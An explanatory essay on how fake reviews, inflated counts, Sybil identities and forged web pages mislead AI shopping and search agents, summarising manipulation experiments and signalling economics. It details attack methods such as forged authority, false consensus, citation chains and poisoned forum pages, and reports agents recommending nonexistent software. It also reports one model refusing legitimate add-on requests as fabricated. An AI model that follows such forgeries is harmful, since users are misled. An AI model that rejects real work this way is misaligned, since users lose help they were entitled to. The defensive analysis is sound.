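# Costly signals and Sybil resistance in the evidence AI agents rely on

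## What AI agents take as evidence, and why it has become cheap to fake

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to search, read and act on a user's behalf. It can compare products and buy one, choose and install a software package, or read a dozen web pages and write an answer that cites three of them. In nearly all of this work, the agent cannot inspect the thing the user cares about, so it relies on signals. A signal is anything observable that an agent treats as evidence of a hidden quality, such as a rating, a badge, a signature on a file or another agent's report. Costly signals and Sybil resistance are ideas from economics and computer security about when signals from strangers deserve any weight, since strangers can lie and can also use many false identities.

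### One purchase and five signals

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy waterproof walking shoes. The agent finds a pair with 4.6 stars from 400 reviews, most with a badge that marks the reviewer as a buyer. Three articles on the best waterproof shoes of 2026 rank this pair first. The seller has a feedback score of 99.5%, and the agent places the order.

The star rating is supposed to summarize what owners think of the shoes. It isn't always a plain average; Amazon, for example, gives more weight to recent reviews and to those from confirmed buyers. The seller could have bought some of the five-star ratings, as well as one-star ratings for the rival pair that the agent passed over.

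The 400 reviews ought to record 400 people's separate experiences, but one person with a language model and 400 accounts could have produced them all. Platforms try to prevent this by texting a code to a phone number before they open an account, but vendors sell verifications that pass this check. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average price for an Amazon account was $0.12, so 400 accounts would cost $48. That is a minimum, because some purchased verifications fail and a new account still has to get its review past the platform's filters. Amazon reports stopping more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023.

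The "Verified Purchase" badge means less than shoppers tend to assume. According to Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, the company checks that the reviewer bought the item on Amazon at a price available to most shoppers. A seller can therefore get the badge on a paid-for review by quietly refunding the buyer in return for five stars.

The three articles ought to give their writers' own judgements, but the shoe company may have written one of them, and the other two may have copied it. Harpreet Chatha, a search-optimisation consultant quoted in Futurism, describes how a firm can get its own article cited, using waterproof shoes as the example. The firm publishes a "best of" list on its own site, ranks its brand above its competitors, and can expect Google's AI answers and ChatGPT to cite the page.

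The seller's score ought to show how earlier customers fared. On eBay, it is the share of buyers leaving feedback who had a positive experience, shown next to the number of buyers who left feedback. eBay's *Seller ratings* tells shoppers that they can be more assured of great service the more buyers have rated a seller positively. That holds as long as the buyers are real and are not the seller or the seller's friends.

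The stakes are higher with software, because the agent runs what it picks, and there is a real example. In early 2026 the security company Silverfort planted a package in ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The package was presented as a tool for managing email and calendars, but it covertly reported the username and network domain of whoever ran it. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the researchers exploited a flaw to add more than 20,000 downloads to the package's counter. The package rose to first place in its category, and within six days users in over 50 cities had run it about 3,900 times. The researchers then asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a package for email and calendar tasks. It chose the planted one and gave as its reason the high score, which the inflated download count had helped to raise. ClawHub's developers fixed the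 flaw within 24 hours of the report.

Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, had already used about 4,000 fake downloads to push a package up the same registry's charts in January. "Anywhere a number implies trustworthiness, someone is gaming it," he told The Stack. Both demonstrations were benign, but forgers also use fake "stars", or popularity votes, to promote malware on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) traced suspicious stars from 2019 to 2024 and found that most promoted short-lived repositories of phishing malware.

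### Posing as many

Several of these forgeries rely on what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain the influence of many. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. An agent registers four identities, and the first three report good dealings with the fourth. A stranger who looks up the fourth sees what appear to be three satisfied customers. The reputation system counts the endorsements as designed, but it has no way to detect that they all come from one party.

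Faked feedback is already common on the registries where AI agents rate each other. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities, and feedback about them, on public blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined over 150,000 feedback records on three chains and flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers, depending on the chain, for coordinated Sybil behaviour. After those reviewers' feedback was removed, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum and 87% of those on Base, another of the chains, had no valid feedback left. Posting a feedback record cost a median of between $0.0027 and $0.055, and *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single top score is enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold.

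A count can mislead even when nobody intends an attack. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone who took a popular post there as the view of a large crowd was overcounting the people behind it.

A system is Sybil-resistant if an attacker gains little or nothing by adding fake identities, or spends more on them than they bring in. A plain count of reviews, downloads or endorsements is not Sybil-resistant unless something outside the count makes each new identity expensive.

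### How much a signal is worth

What should the agent conclude from 4.6 stars? The standard tool is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for using it is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If one in five pairs of this type of shoe keeps water out, the odds that a given pair is good are 1 to 4 before the agent looks at any rating. If 80% of good pairs and 20% of bad pairs are rated above 4.5 stars, such a rating has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. Multiplying 1/4 by 4 gives even odds, so a pair with that rating has a 50% chance of being good.

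If the makers of bad shoes buy ratings until 60% of bad pairs are rated above 4.5 stars, the ratio drops to 80/60, or about 1.33, and the odds become 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The shoes on the screen look the same as before, but a high rating is now more common among bad pairs. The less a fake rating costs, the more bad sellers will have one and the closer the ratio will fall to 1, where the rating carries no information. If bad sellers buy high ratings more reliably than good sellers earn them, the ratio falls below 1 and a high rating becomes evidence that the shoes are bad.

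### Real, independent, true

Three properties of a statement are easy to confuse: coming from a real party, being independent of the other statements, and being true.

A joke by the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain pulls them apart rather well. In early 2026 he published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place, on the strength of a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Within 24 hours Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating it, as he relates in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. (Anthropic's Claude did not fall for it, and Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT had dropped the claim.)

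A real, named journalist wrote the article and put it on his own site, and if he had signed the file cryptographically, the signature would have been valid. But the pages that seemed to support his claim all traced back to a single invention. When a reporter at Business Insider published a rival claim to the title, the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He guesses this was because his version by then appeared on several pages: his own site, a few blogs, and a BBC article that repeated the story in order to say it was false.

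Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, makes the same point with six analysts who all predict that a firm will default. One has read the firm's audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and a third has interviewed its suppliers. The other three give different, detailed arguments, but drew them all from one credit-rating report. An agent that only counts analysts would give the two groups equal weight. In the shoe example, suppose each of the three articles has a likelihood ratio of 4. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 64, and starting odds of 1 to 4 become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second and third merely restate the first, they add nothing, and the probability rises only to 50%. The agent can't reliably tell these cases apart by wording, because copies can differ in every sentence and, as Bara points out, honest observers working separately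 can produce nearly identical reports.

Testers who are real and work independently can still be wrong. Three of them can each try the shoes in the rain for a week and all miss a seam that opens in the second month. An account under a false name may be the only one to mention the seam.

Most tools against fabrication help establish where evidence came from. A verified-purchase badge ties a review to a transaction. A provenance credential, a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how it was changed, ties a photograph to a camera or a publisher. It also helps in judging independence when the record shows that two files share a source. Proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a human who has not already enrolled, stops one person from posing as 400 reviewers, but it doesn't stop a seller from paying 400 people to write reviews. The tool that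 comes closest to addressing truth is a stake, meaning money or reputation that a party puts up and can lose if its statement turns out to be false. But someone still has to discover that the statement is false, because neither a stake nor any of the other tools checks the product itself.

### Why the old cues worked

For a long time, people did without such tools and relied on rougher cues. They trusted reviews that were well written and specific, and they trusted many people over one. Platforms still teach reviewers to write this way. Amazon's advice to reviewers includes a model comment saying that a coffee maker brews fast and keeps coffee hot for hours but has a carafe that is hard to clean.

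The cue was sound because such a sentence was harder to write for someone who did not own the machine. An owner could write it from memory in a minute. Anyone else had to invent a plausible flaw, and a different one for each review. At five minutes each, 400 invented reviews would take about 33 hours. A liar could still do that work, so the cue never proved that a review was honest.

Language models have nearly eliminated the cost of writing fake reviews. In July 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost $0.0006 per thousand tokens of output (a token is a word or a fragment of one), according to the price history that Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) compiled in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*. At that price, four hundred reviews of about 150 tokens each would have cost less than four cents. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover also studied 13.8 million reviews on the site Trustpilot. In the week after OpenAI cut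 a price or released a model, ratings in unverified reviews fell relative to those in verified ones, with more one-star reviews and fewer five-star ones. New models, not price cuts, drove the shift, which fits the idea that text was already so cheap by 2023 that only its quality still held forgers back. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover think firms were attacking competitors, though they acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may just be better at catching self-praise. They could not see the reviews that Trustpilot had removed, so they could not estimate how much of the site is machine-written.

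Honest people use the same models, so the quality of the prose no longer shows whether a reviewer is an amateur or owns the product. A buyer with a real complaint and poor English can now post three polished paragraphs. The forger's remaining costs have little to do with writing. Phone verification for a fake account averaged $4.93 in Japan and $0.10 in the UK over the year to July 2025, and the Cambridge researchers attribute Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. Detailed prose used to be a costly signal, meaning one that carries information because it costs more to send falsely than honestly.

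Machines now also do much of the reading. A shopper reads perhaps five reviews, so the other 395 mattered mainly for their number. An agent can read all of them in seconds, which makes it worthwhile for a forger to fill them with consistent detail. The forger can also run a model like the buyer's and rewrite the page until that model picks the forger's shoe. Since many agents run on the same few models, a page that persuades one may persuade many others. Users also often don't see where a claim came from. Germain remarks that people who find him ranked first on his own website will suspect bias, but people who read the claim in a chatbot's answer seldom click through to see whose page it was.

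AI agents could check evidence more thoroughly than most shoppers have the patience to. Even when buying a pair of shoes, an agent could check the signature on every photograph, set aside every review without a purchase behind it, and trace three agreeing articles back to the press release they came from. Whether agents do any of this without being told to is a question for experiment.

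## How AI agents respond to ratings, authority and false pages

Most agents do little of this checking by default. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they generally took ratings, endorsements and web pages at face value, although a few models noticed forgeries that others repeated. Most of the tested models were released between 2024 and spring 2026. Later models may do better or worse, so the differences between conditions will probably remain accurate for longer than any single percentage.

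### Two products and one added line

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before an agent sees them. In a test shop, the agent had two product pages open, from the same category and with similar prices and ratings, and had to put one product in the cart. In some trials ABxLab added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" Seventeen models went through more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people each made 50 choices between the same pairs.

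Ratings influenced the agents' choices most. In 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 34 to 81 percentage points. For people it raised the chance by 5 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a group of 30. Thirteen models also favoured the cheaper product, by 15 to 34 points, compared with 9 for people. When both products had the same rating, price became the main influence, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper one by 93 points.

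The added lines shifted choices by up to 37 points in ordinary pairs, compared with 10 for people. When the two products had the same rating and price, the largest shift was 62 points, in GPT-4o. The most effective line named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. A few models chose mainly by page order. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, nearly always bought whichever product it had seen first.

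Cherep and colleagues call these responses biases, which is a little harsh. Neither product was the right answer, and a buyer who knows nothing else should take the higher-rated one every time, even if the rating is only weak evidence. People's choices may have varied more because people have their own tastes. The agents' response was close to all-or-nothing, and this matters for forgery. A modest gap in price or rating was often enough to decide the choice, so larger gaps added little. A seller who buys enough reviews to move from 4.5 stars to 4.6 might therefore gain most of what a full extra star would bring.

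When the instructions mentioned that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, an expert endorsement had almost no effect on the agents' choices. When the instructions mentioned that the user valued such recommendations, the agents followed the endorsement almost every time and paid little attention to price or rating.

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set tasks with a right answer. In the shopping version, one product met every requirement in the request and each of the others missed one. They then attached a false claim to one of the inferior products. A claim of high sales cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 86.5% to 62.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 89.5% to 71%. In a hiring version, an invented endorsement from an authority cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 41.5%, but DeepSeek-R1's fell by only 5.5 points.

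The damage from false claims depended on how close the options were. In the hiring task, a false endorsement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5% when the weaker candidates missed one of three requirements. When they missed two, accuracy stayed around 99% with or without the endorsement. So false claims do the most harm when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a shopper most needs the ratings. With a warning in the instructions, GPT-4o's loss from false sales claims fell from 19.5 points to 8.5.

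### Invented awards in a simulated market

In October 2025, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market of AI agents in *Magentic Marketplace*. Some agents bought meals or building work for customers, and others sold them for businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, and a purchase that lacked any of them was worth nothing. Some businesses listed invented Michelin and James Beard honours in their descriptions, while others claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted a made-up review.

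Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more money to the businesses with false claims.

GPT-4.1's result is odd, because in ABxLab a single added line had moved its choices by 30 points in ordinary pairs and by 57 between matched products. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A buyer in the simulated market had a checklist and could ask a restaurant about its menu or parking, so the awards were irrelevant. In ABxLab the agent had no stated preferences, and in the matched pairs the added line was one of the few differences between the products. The apparent source of the false claims may also matter, since in the market they were in a business's description of itself, while in ABxLab they looked like part of the shop's page. Neither experiment tested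 these explanations, though the first fits what Tang and colleagues found about near-equal options.

Sonnet 4.5 resisted invented awards, but like every other model it favoured whichever business made the first offer. The models took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took it every time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. Replying quickly is no harder for a bad restaurant than for a good one, so a quick reply carries no information about the food.

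When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

### Forged pages in search results

Agents answer many questions from several web pages rather than a shop's listing, and a forger can supply those pages. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works. Its framework, SearchGEO, stores real Google results and swaps in fabricated ones before the agent sees them. Thirteen models each answered 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology seven times, once with clean results and once under each of six manipulations, for a total of 308 cases per model. A manipulation succeeded if the final answer recommended the product or service that the fake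 pages promoted.

Three of the manipulations forged the usual reasons for trusting a page:

- Forged authority: the top result came from an invented institution, complete with credentials and academic formatting.
- False consensus: the top three results looked like an institution's page, a news article and a forum thread, and all made the same recommendation without mentioning one another.
- Citation chain: a review cited an invented authority, and a forum post cited them both.

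The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Forged authority | False consensus | Citation chain | All six manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 21.2 |
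| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| Average of all 13 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 13.4 |

The choice of model mattered more than the subject of the question or the type of forgery. A cheaper model from the same company could also be much weaker, as with the two Claude models, and a user of a shopping app may not know which model the app uses.

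The other three manipulations hid text in a page's code or in its search summary, and each succeeded less than 3% of the time on average. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden commands to recommend a product worked in 2.3% of cases, while hidden text in the same place written as evidence worked in 18.2%. Chen and colleagues think that safety training has taught models to refuse instructions they find on web pages. Such training would not stop a model from believing an invented study, because the study contains no instructions.

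In a test of how the number of forged pages affects success, run only on Gemini 3 Flash, one page from the false consensus succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. (The 73% in the table comes from the main run.) Showing the same forged institution two or three times made almost no difference. The model therefore discounted plain repetition but gave full credit to pages that merely looked different, which is the same error as counting all six analysts in Bara's example as independent.

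The success rate did not capture all the harm, because in 15% of the citation-chain cases counted as failures, the answer still shifted noticeably towards the promoted product. The models also did not reliably notice the manipulation afterwards. On consumer-technology questions, they rated the credibility of their own manipulated answers at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an outside model rated the same answers at 0.30.

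Chen and colleagues also tried instructing agents to scrutinise and cross-check sources. This lowered the attacks' overall success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. The software around the model also affected the results. Running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw, the agent from Silverfort's demonstration, raised the success rate of forged authority by 32 points, but running two other models inside it lowered that rate.

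None of these figures is a rate for the open web, because SearchGEO guarantees that the fake pages reach the top results. A real forger has to get them there, and the experiment doesn't measure how much money or effort that takes.

### Rejecting the real thing

A success rate of 0.0% could mean that the model can tell forged pages from real ones, or that it rejects a great deal of both. Chen and colleagues saw signs of each in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main test, it often described the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results, much as a careful reader would. They then gave it ordinary search results, with nothing forged in them, and asked it to recommend OpenClaw add-ons for ten tasks with real consequences, such as booking travel. Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the 10 cases, and in 8 of them it dismissed OpenClaw, or the idea of an add-on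 for it, as fabricated or unsafe.

GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer in all ten cases. But when three forged pages promoted an add-on that did not exist, it recommended the add-on in all ten and supplied the command to install it, while Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. In a further 18 cases across three add-on systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fakes and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Forged pages had fooled GPT-5.4-mini in only 0.8% of the main cases.

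A likely reason is that GPT-5.4-mini had been relying on memory. It ran few searches in the main test, and Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT models depend on what they learned in training. That would protect a model on questions about well-known medicines or banks, where an unfamiliar brand looks out of place, but not on questions about software that appeared after the training data ended. If so, a model's score on familiar subjects is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

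Sonnet's refusals seem to have been narrow, and they depended on the stakes. When four of the tasks became read-only, such as summarizing flight prices instead of booking a flight, it stopped calling OpenClaw fake, though it still gave no useful answer in 75% of cases. Small checks on another agent system (three cases) and on ordinary developer tools (eight) found no false rejections. Suspicion of OpenClaw add-ons was understandable in 2026, but the user in those ten cases had asked about real software, and an agent that rejects both real and fake software has learned no more from the evidence than one that accepts both.

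### One false article among thousands

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, generated four fictional worlds so that agents could not rely on memory. The worlds contained 15,476 articles on 77 websites about companies, lawsuits and technical standards that don't exist. They also wrote 587 questions that GPT-5 could not reliably answer without searching. In half of the trials, they placed one plausible false article at the top of the agent's first search results. The true answer remained available, spread over several other articles, and the agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

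With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. The agents hardly reacted to the conflict between sources. GPT-5, for example, averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. The agents also remained highly confident in their wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it.

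The six models were all OpenAI's, from 2024 and 2025, and they worked from a bare prompt with no advice about checking, so a finished product might do better. The human group was small and saw only one of the worlds. Even so, the result is hard to excuse because the forgery was easy to detect. The false claim typically appeared in one article and the true one in several, so counting sources would have caught it, although that rule fails badly against a false consensus.

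An agent can also give a wrong answer when nothing has been forged. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes search agents that find an accurate page about a similar question and use it to answer the user's question. In the shoe example, an agent might cite an accurate test of the leather version as proof that the mesh version keeps water out. Instructions to check each detail of the question reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. A signature or badge wouldn't help, since the page is already authentic and accurate.

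### Do longer investigations help?

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues found that a single misleading document can often lead a deep-research agent to a false conclusion, even though these agents run many searches and write long reports with citations. They ran 100 research tasks on two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. Without planted material, no report reached the false conclusion they had prepared for it. With one misleading document among the sources, an average of 54.7% of reports did.

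The models could spot these documents. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked five models to check each document with a search engine, and kept only the documents that all five judged misleading. Three of the five models later ran the research agents. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for example, could identify a document as false when asked to check it, then adopt its conclusion when asked to write a report.

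Timing made the largest difference. A document that arrived before the research began led to the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports, compared with 85.5% for one that arrived just before the writing stage. When the document arrived early, what the agent read afterwards could displace it.

A document's appearance also affected how often it succeeded, even though the documents all supported the same false conclusion. Documents styled as research papers succeeded in 61% of reports, compared with 37.5% for those styled as social-media posts. Attributing a document to a prestigious institution instead of an obscure one raised the rate from 46% to 61%, and in Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, from 8% to 54%. Anyone can type a prestigious institution's name, or invent a similar one, in seconds, without the years it takes to earn a real affiliation. With extra instructions to verify evidence,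 a second agent to check the finished report, or both, between 15% and 62% of DeerFlow's reports still contained the false conclusion, depending on the model.

### Search rank and the number of false pages

Direct comparisons suggest that a false page's rank has a small effect at most, once the page is among the results. Chen and colleagues moved forged pages up and down a list of ten and found no significant effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Zhu and colleagues placed theirs at the front, throughout or at the back of the results, and adoption was 66.2%, 65.5% and 64.5%, respectively. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents anchor on the top result, but they tested only that position.

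The two views may both be partly right, because the experiments differed in design. In the fictional worlds, the agent saw only titles, domains and short summaries and had to choose which articles to open, so a high rank could have determined what it read. SearchGEO usually supplied the text of every page along with the results. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an audit design that would suit a sharper test. Six models receive the same ten articles in the same shuffled order, including one article of misinformation, and choose which to open. On the open web, rank also determines whether a page appears in the first ten results, but the experiments covered only pages that were already there.

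The findings on the number of sources are harder to reconcile. On Gemini 3 Flash, three distinct sources worked twice as well as one. In Zhu and colleagues' open systems, extra documents made little difference, with adoption at 54.7% for one document, 61% for three and 58.3% for five. But in the same study, adoption by Gemini Deep Research rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off.

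Part of the explanation may be that the open systems had less room to rise. If one document already persuades an agent in more than half of its reports, the agent may never use the planted material in the rest, however much of it there is. Both Gemini systems started lower. Variety could matter as well. Chen and colleagues' pages imitated different kinds of source, while the documents in the other study were all papers from prestigious-sounding institutions, which is closer to the repetition that did not sway Gemini 3 Flash. But documents of that kind did sway Gemini Deep Research, so variety can't fully explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues also had no access to Google's search system and had to supply those documents as local files. An agent may read more of what a user supplies, or trust it more. The pattern may also just be a trait of Gemini models. Neither study varied these factors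 one at a time.

The practical difference for users is modest. A single false page changed at least a quarter of the answers on each of these systems, and no result suggests that agents become more suspicious as the number of false pages grows.

### Many searches, few pages

Deep-research agents draw on fewer sources than their long lists of citations suggest. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested five systems with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and dating apps. In the three open systems, between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. The same few pages came up repeatedly for different questions. One of the systems, OmniThink, retrieved a single YouTube page for 11 product-comparison questions.

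Among the commercial products, Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from such sites and cited one YouTube video in answers to 19 questions about cancelling an internet contract. OpenAI Deep Research took 0.4% from them, or three citations in 176 reports. Agents also read pages they don't cite, so both figures are lower bounds on exposure.

Zhang and colleagues measured the danger without putting anything false on the live web by altering search results inside their own copies of the open systems, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They added a short recommendation for an invented business or product to one frequently retrieved page per topic. When a search returned the altered page, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned the invented business or product. Across all runs, including those in which the page was never returned, 22% to 37% of reports did. When the altered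 page was returned, the agents often recommended an invented roadside-assistance service, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of reports.

After moderators of a medical supplements forum reported real attempts of this kind, Zhang and colleagues ran another 460 supplement questions through one of the systems. One in ten of the resulting reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

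Because of this concentration, one fake comment can reach everyone whose question leads to that page, however they word it, with no extra work by the forger. It can also reach users of different products, since two of the open systems kept returning to 37 of the same public pages. An agent that runs twenty searches may consult far fewer than twenty independent sources, because the searches converge.

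Simple filters did badly. The planted text was, if anything, more fluent than the genuine comments around it, so a filter for garbled writing would have removed the genuine comments instead. Blocking all the public-posting sites stopped the attack and lowered an automated quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues caution that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and would hardly change if answers left out first-hand experience.

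## When a signal is costly to fake, and what happened when writing became cheap

The agents in these experiments often weighed a signal that someone could forge in seconds as heavily as one that takes years to earn. The economics of signalling explains why this is a mistake. Even strangers with opposed interests can inform each other, provided that sending a false signal would leave the sender worse off.

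### Spence's argument in numbers

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how a degree could raise a graduate's pay even if the graduate learned nothing useful. Suppose employers cannot tell able workers, who each produce 2 units of value, from less able workers, who each produce 1. Schooling changes neither figure, but each unit of it costs a less able worker 1, in money and effort, and an able worker only 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

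The less able worker would have to spend 1.5 on schooling to gain 1 in pay, so doesn't enrol, while the able worker spends only 0.75 for the same gain, so does enrol. Everyone who reaches the threshold is therefore able, employers find that their rule works, and nobody has a reason to change. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would have the same effect. Below 1, the less able would enrol too, and above 2, nobody would.

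In general, a signal separates senders who have the quality from senders who lack it when

cost to an honest sender < benefit of being believed < cost to a dishonest sender

Employers can use schooling to tell the two workers apart only because it costs one worker more than the other. If the required schooling cost both workers 0.75, both would get it, and if it cost both 1.5, neither would. Employers would learn nothing in either case. Similarly, a shopping site can't identify good sellers just by charging $500 for a "trusted" badge, because a bad seller who expects to earn $5,000 from it will pay too.

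A guarantee is a better signal. Suppose a shoe company promises an $80 refund for any pair that leaks, and earns an extra $10 of profit per pair when buyers believe its shoes are waterproof. The promise costs an honest company $1.60 a pair on average if 2% of its shoes leak, but costs a dishonest one $40 if half of its shoes leak, so only the honest company profits from making it. This works only if companies have to keep the promise, since either one can write it for free.

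Separation can also be wasteful. If three-quarters of Spence's workers are able and nobody can signal, competing employers pay everyone the average, 1.75. With signalling, employers can tell the two groups apart, but every worker is worse off. The able earn 2 and spend 0.75 on the signal, which leaves them 1.25, and the less able earn 1.

In Spence's model, both kinds of worker benefit equally from being believed. When the benefits differ, a signal can separate senders even if it costs them all the same. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that heavy advertising can indicate a good product, because only a seller whose customers come back will recover the expense. This gives an agent little help with a seller who plans to disappear and return under a new name.

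### Adding up the forger's bill

A forger has to consider penalties as well as production:

cost of faking = cost of producing the fake + chance of being caught × loss if caught

If a fake review costs $1 to produce and post, and one in ten leads to a loss of $50 in frozen earnings and discarded accounts, faking a review costs $6 on average. An honest reviewer may spend as much on producing a review but has far less reason to fear the penalty. Enforcement can therefore make faking more expensive than honest reviewing, which matters more now that language models write for honest and dishonest people at the same price. But the penalty can't exceed what the forger has to lose, so it is small when the forger risks only an account bought for a few cents.

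Faking reviews is profitable when the gain from the whole deception exceeds the cost of all the fakes it needs. Suppose a shoe has 100 genuine reviews averaging 4.2 stars, and its seller wants an average of 4.6. That takes 100 fake five-star reviews, which cost $600 at $6 each. If the higher rating brings 500 more sales at $10 profit each, the seller makes $5,000 before paying for the reviews. To deter this seller, a fake review would have to cost more than $50, even though each sale earns only $10.

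A large number of genuine reviews offers some protection. If there were 10,000 of them with the same average rating, the seller would need 10,000 fakes, which would cost $60,000. But forgers can spread some costs over many fakes, since the same software can post thousands of reviews and the same accounts can serve several clients. Faking at scale can also hurt forgers if one exposed account leads investigators to all the others.

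A false web page is cheap by this measure. In the search experiments, one page was often enough to change an answer, so a forger often needs to make only one fake and gains from every agent that reads it.

### When talk is free

Much of what an agent reads online is cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that take no money or effort to make, whether true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such statements can inform a listener only as far as the speaker's interests overlap with the listener's.

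Their model fits a shop assistant who knows how waterproof a pair of shoes is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The customer wants an accurate estimate, but the assistant wants that estimate to be 0.1 too high. The customer can't rely on an exact figure, because the assistant would add 0.1, the customer would subtract it, and the assistant would then add more.

The assistant can still be truthful if its claims are coarser. Suppose it says "light rain" for any pair below 0.3 and "heavy rain" for any pair above 0.3. The customer then estimates the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. For a pair at exactly 0.3, the assistant would like the customer to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. It prefers to say "light rain" for any worse pair and "heavy rain" for any better one, so it has no reason to lie. With a bias of 0.1, the assistant would misreport some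 pairs if there were more than two categories. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the customer can learn nothing from what the assistant says.

If a seller wants the sale regardless of the weather, an agent should infer almost nothing from the seller's statement that the shoes are waterproof. The seller's size chart deserves more trust. Buyers return shoes that don't fit, and the seller usually loses money on the return, so the seller wants the chart to be accurate.

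### Must honest signals be expensive?

Biologists separately developed a similar theory. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail persuades peahens because only a healthy male could survive with such a handicap. Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which such signals are stable. Its central condition, which resembles Spence's, is that the same display must harm a weak male more than a strong one.

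In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001), Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom showed that a signal need not be costly for honest senders, though many readers had concluded that it must be. Senders stay honest because lying would be costly, and they don't incur that cost if they don't lie. Dustin Penn and Számadó went further in 2020, arguing that the handicap principle was an error and that Grafen's model had never supported Zahavi's claim that waste makes signals honest.

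The black markings on a female paper wasp's face indicate her size and rank, and the pigment seems to take few resources to make. In 2004 Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered the markings on some wasps and staged contests between strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered faces than toward losers with untouched ones. A weak wasp could therefore grow an impressive face easily, but she would suffer more aggression when she lost a fight.

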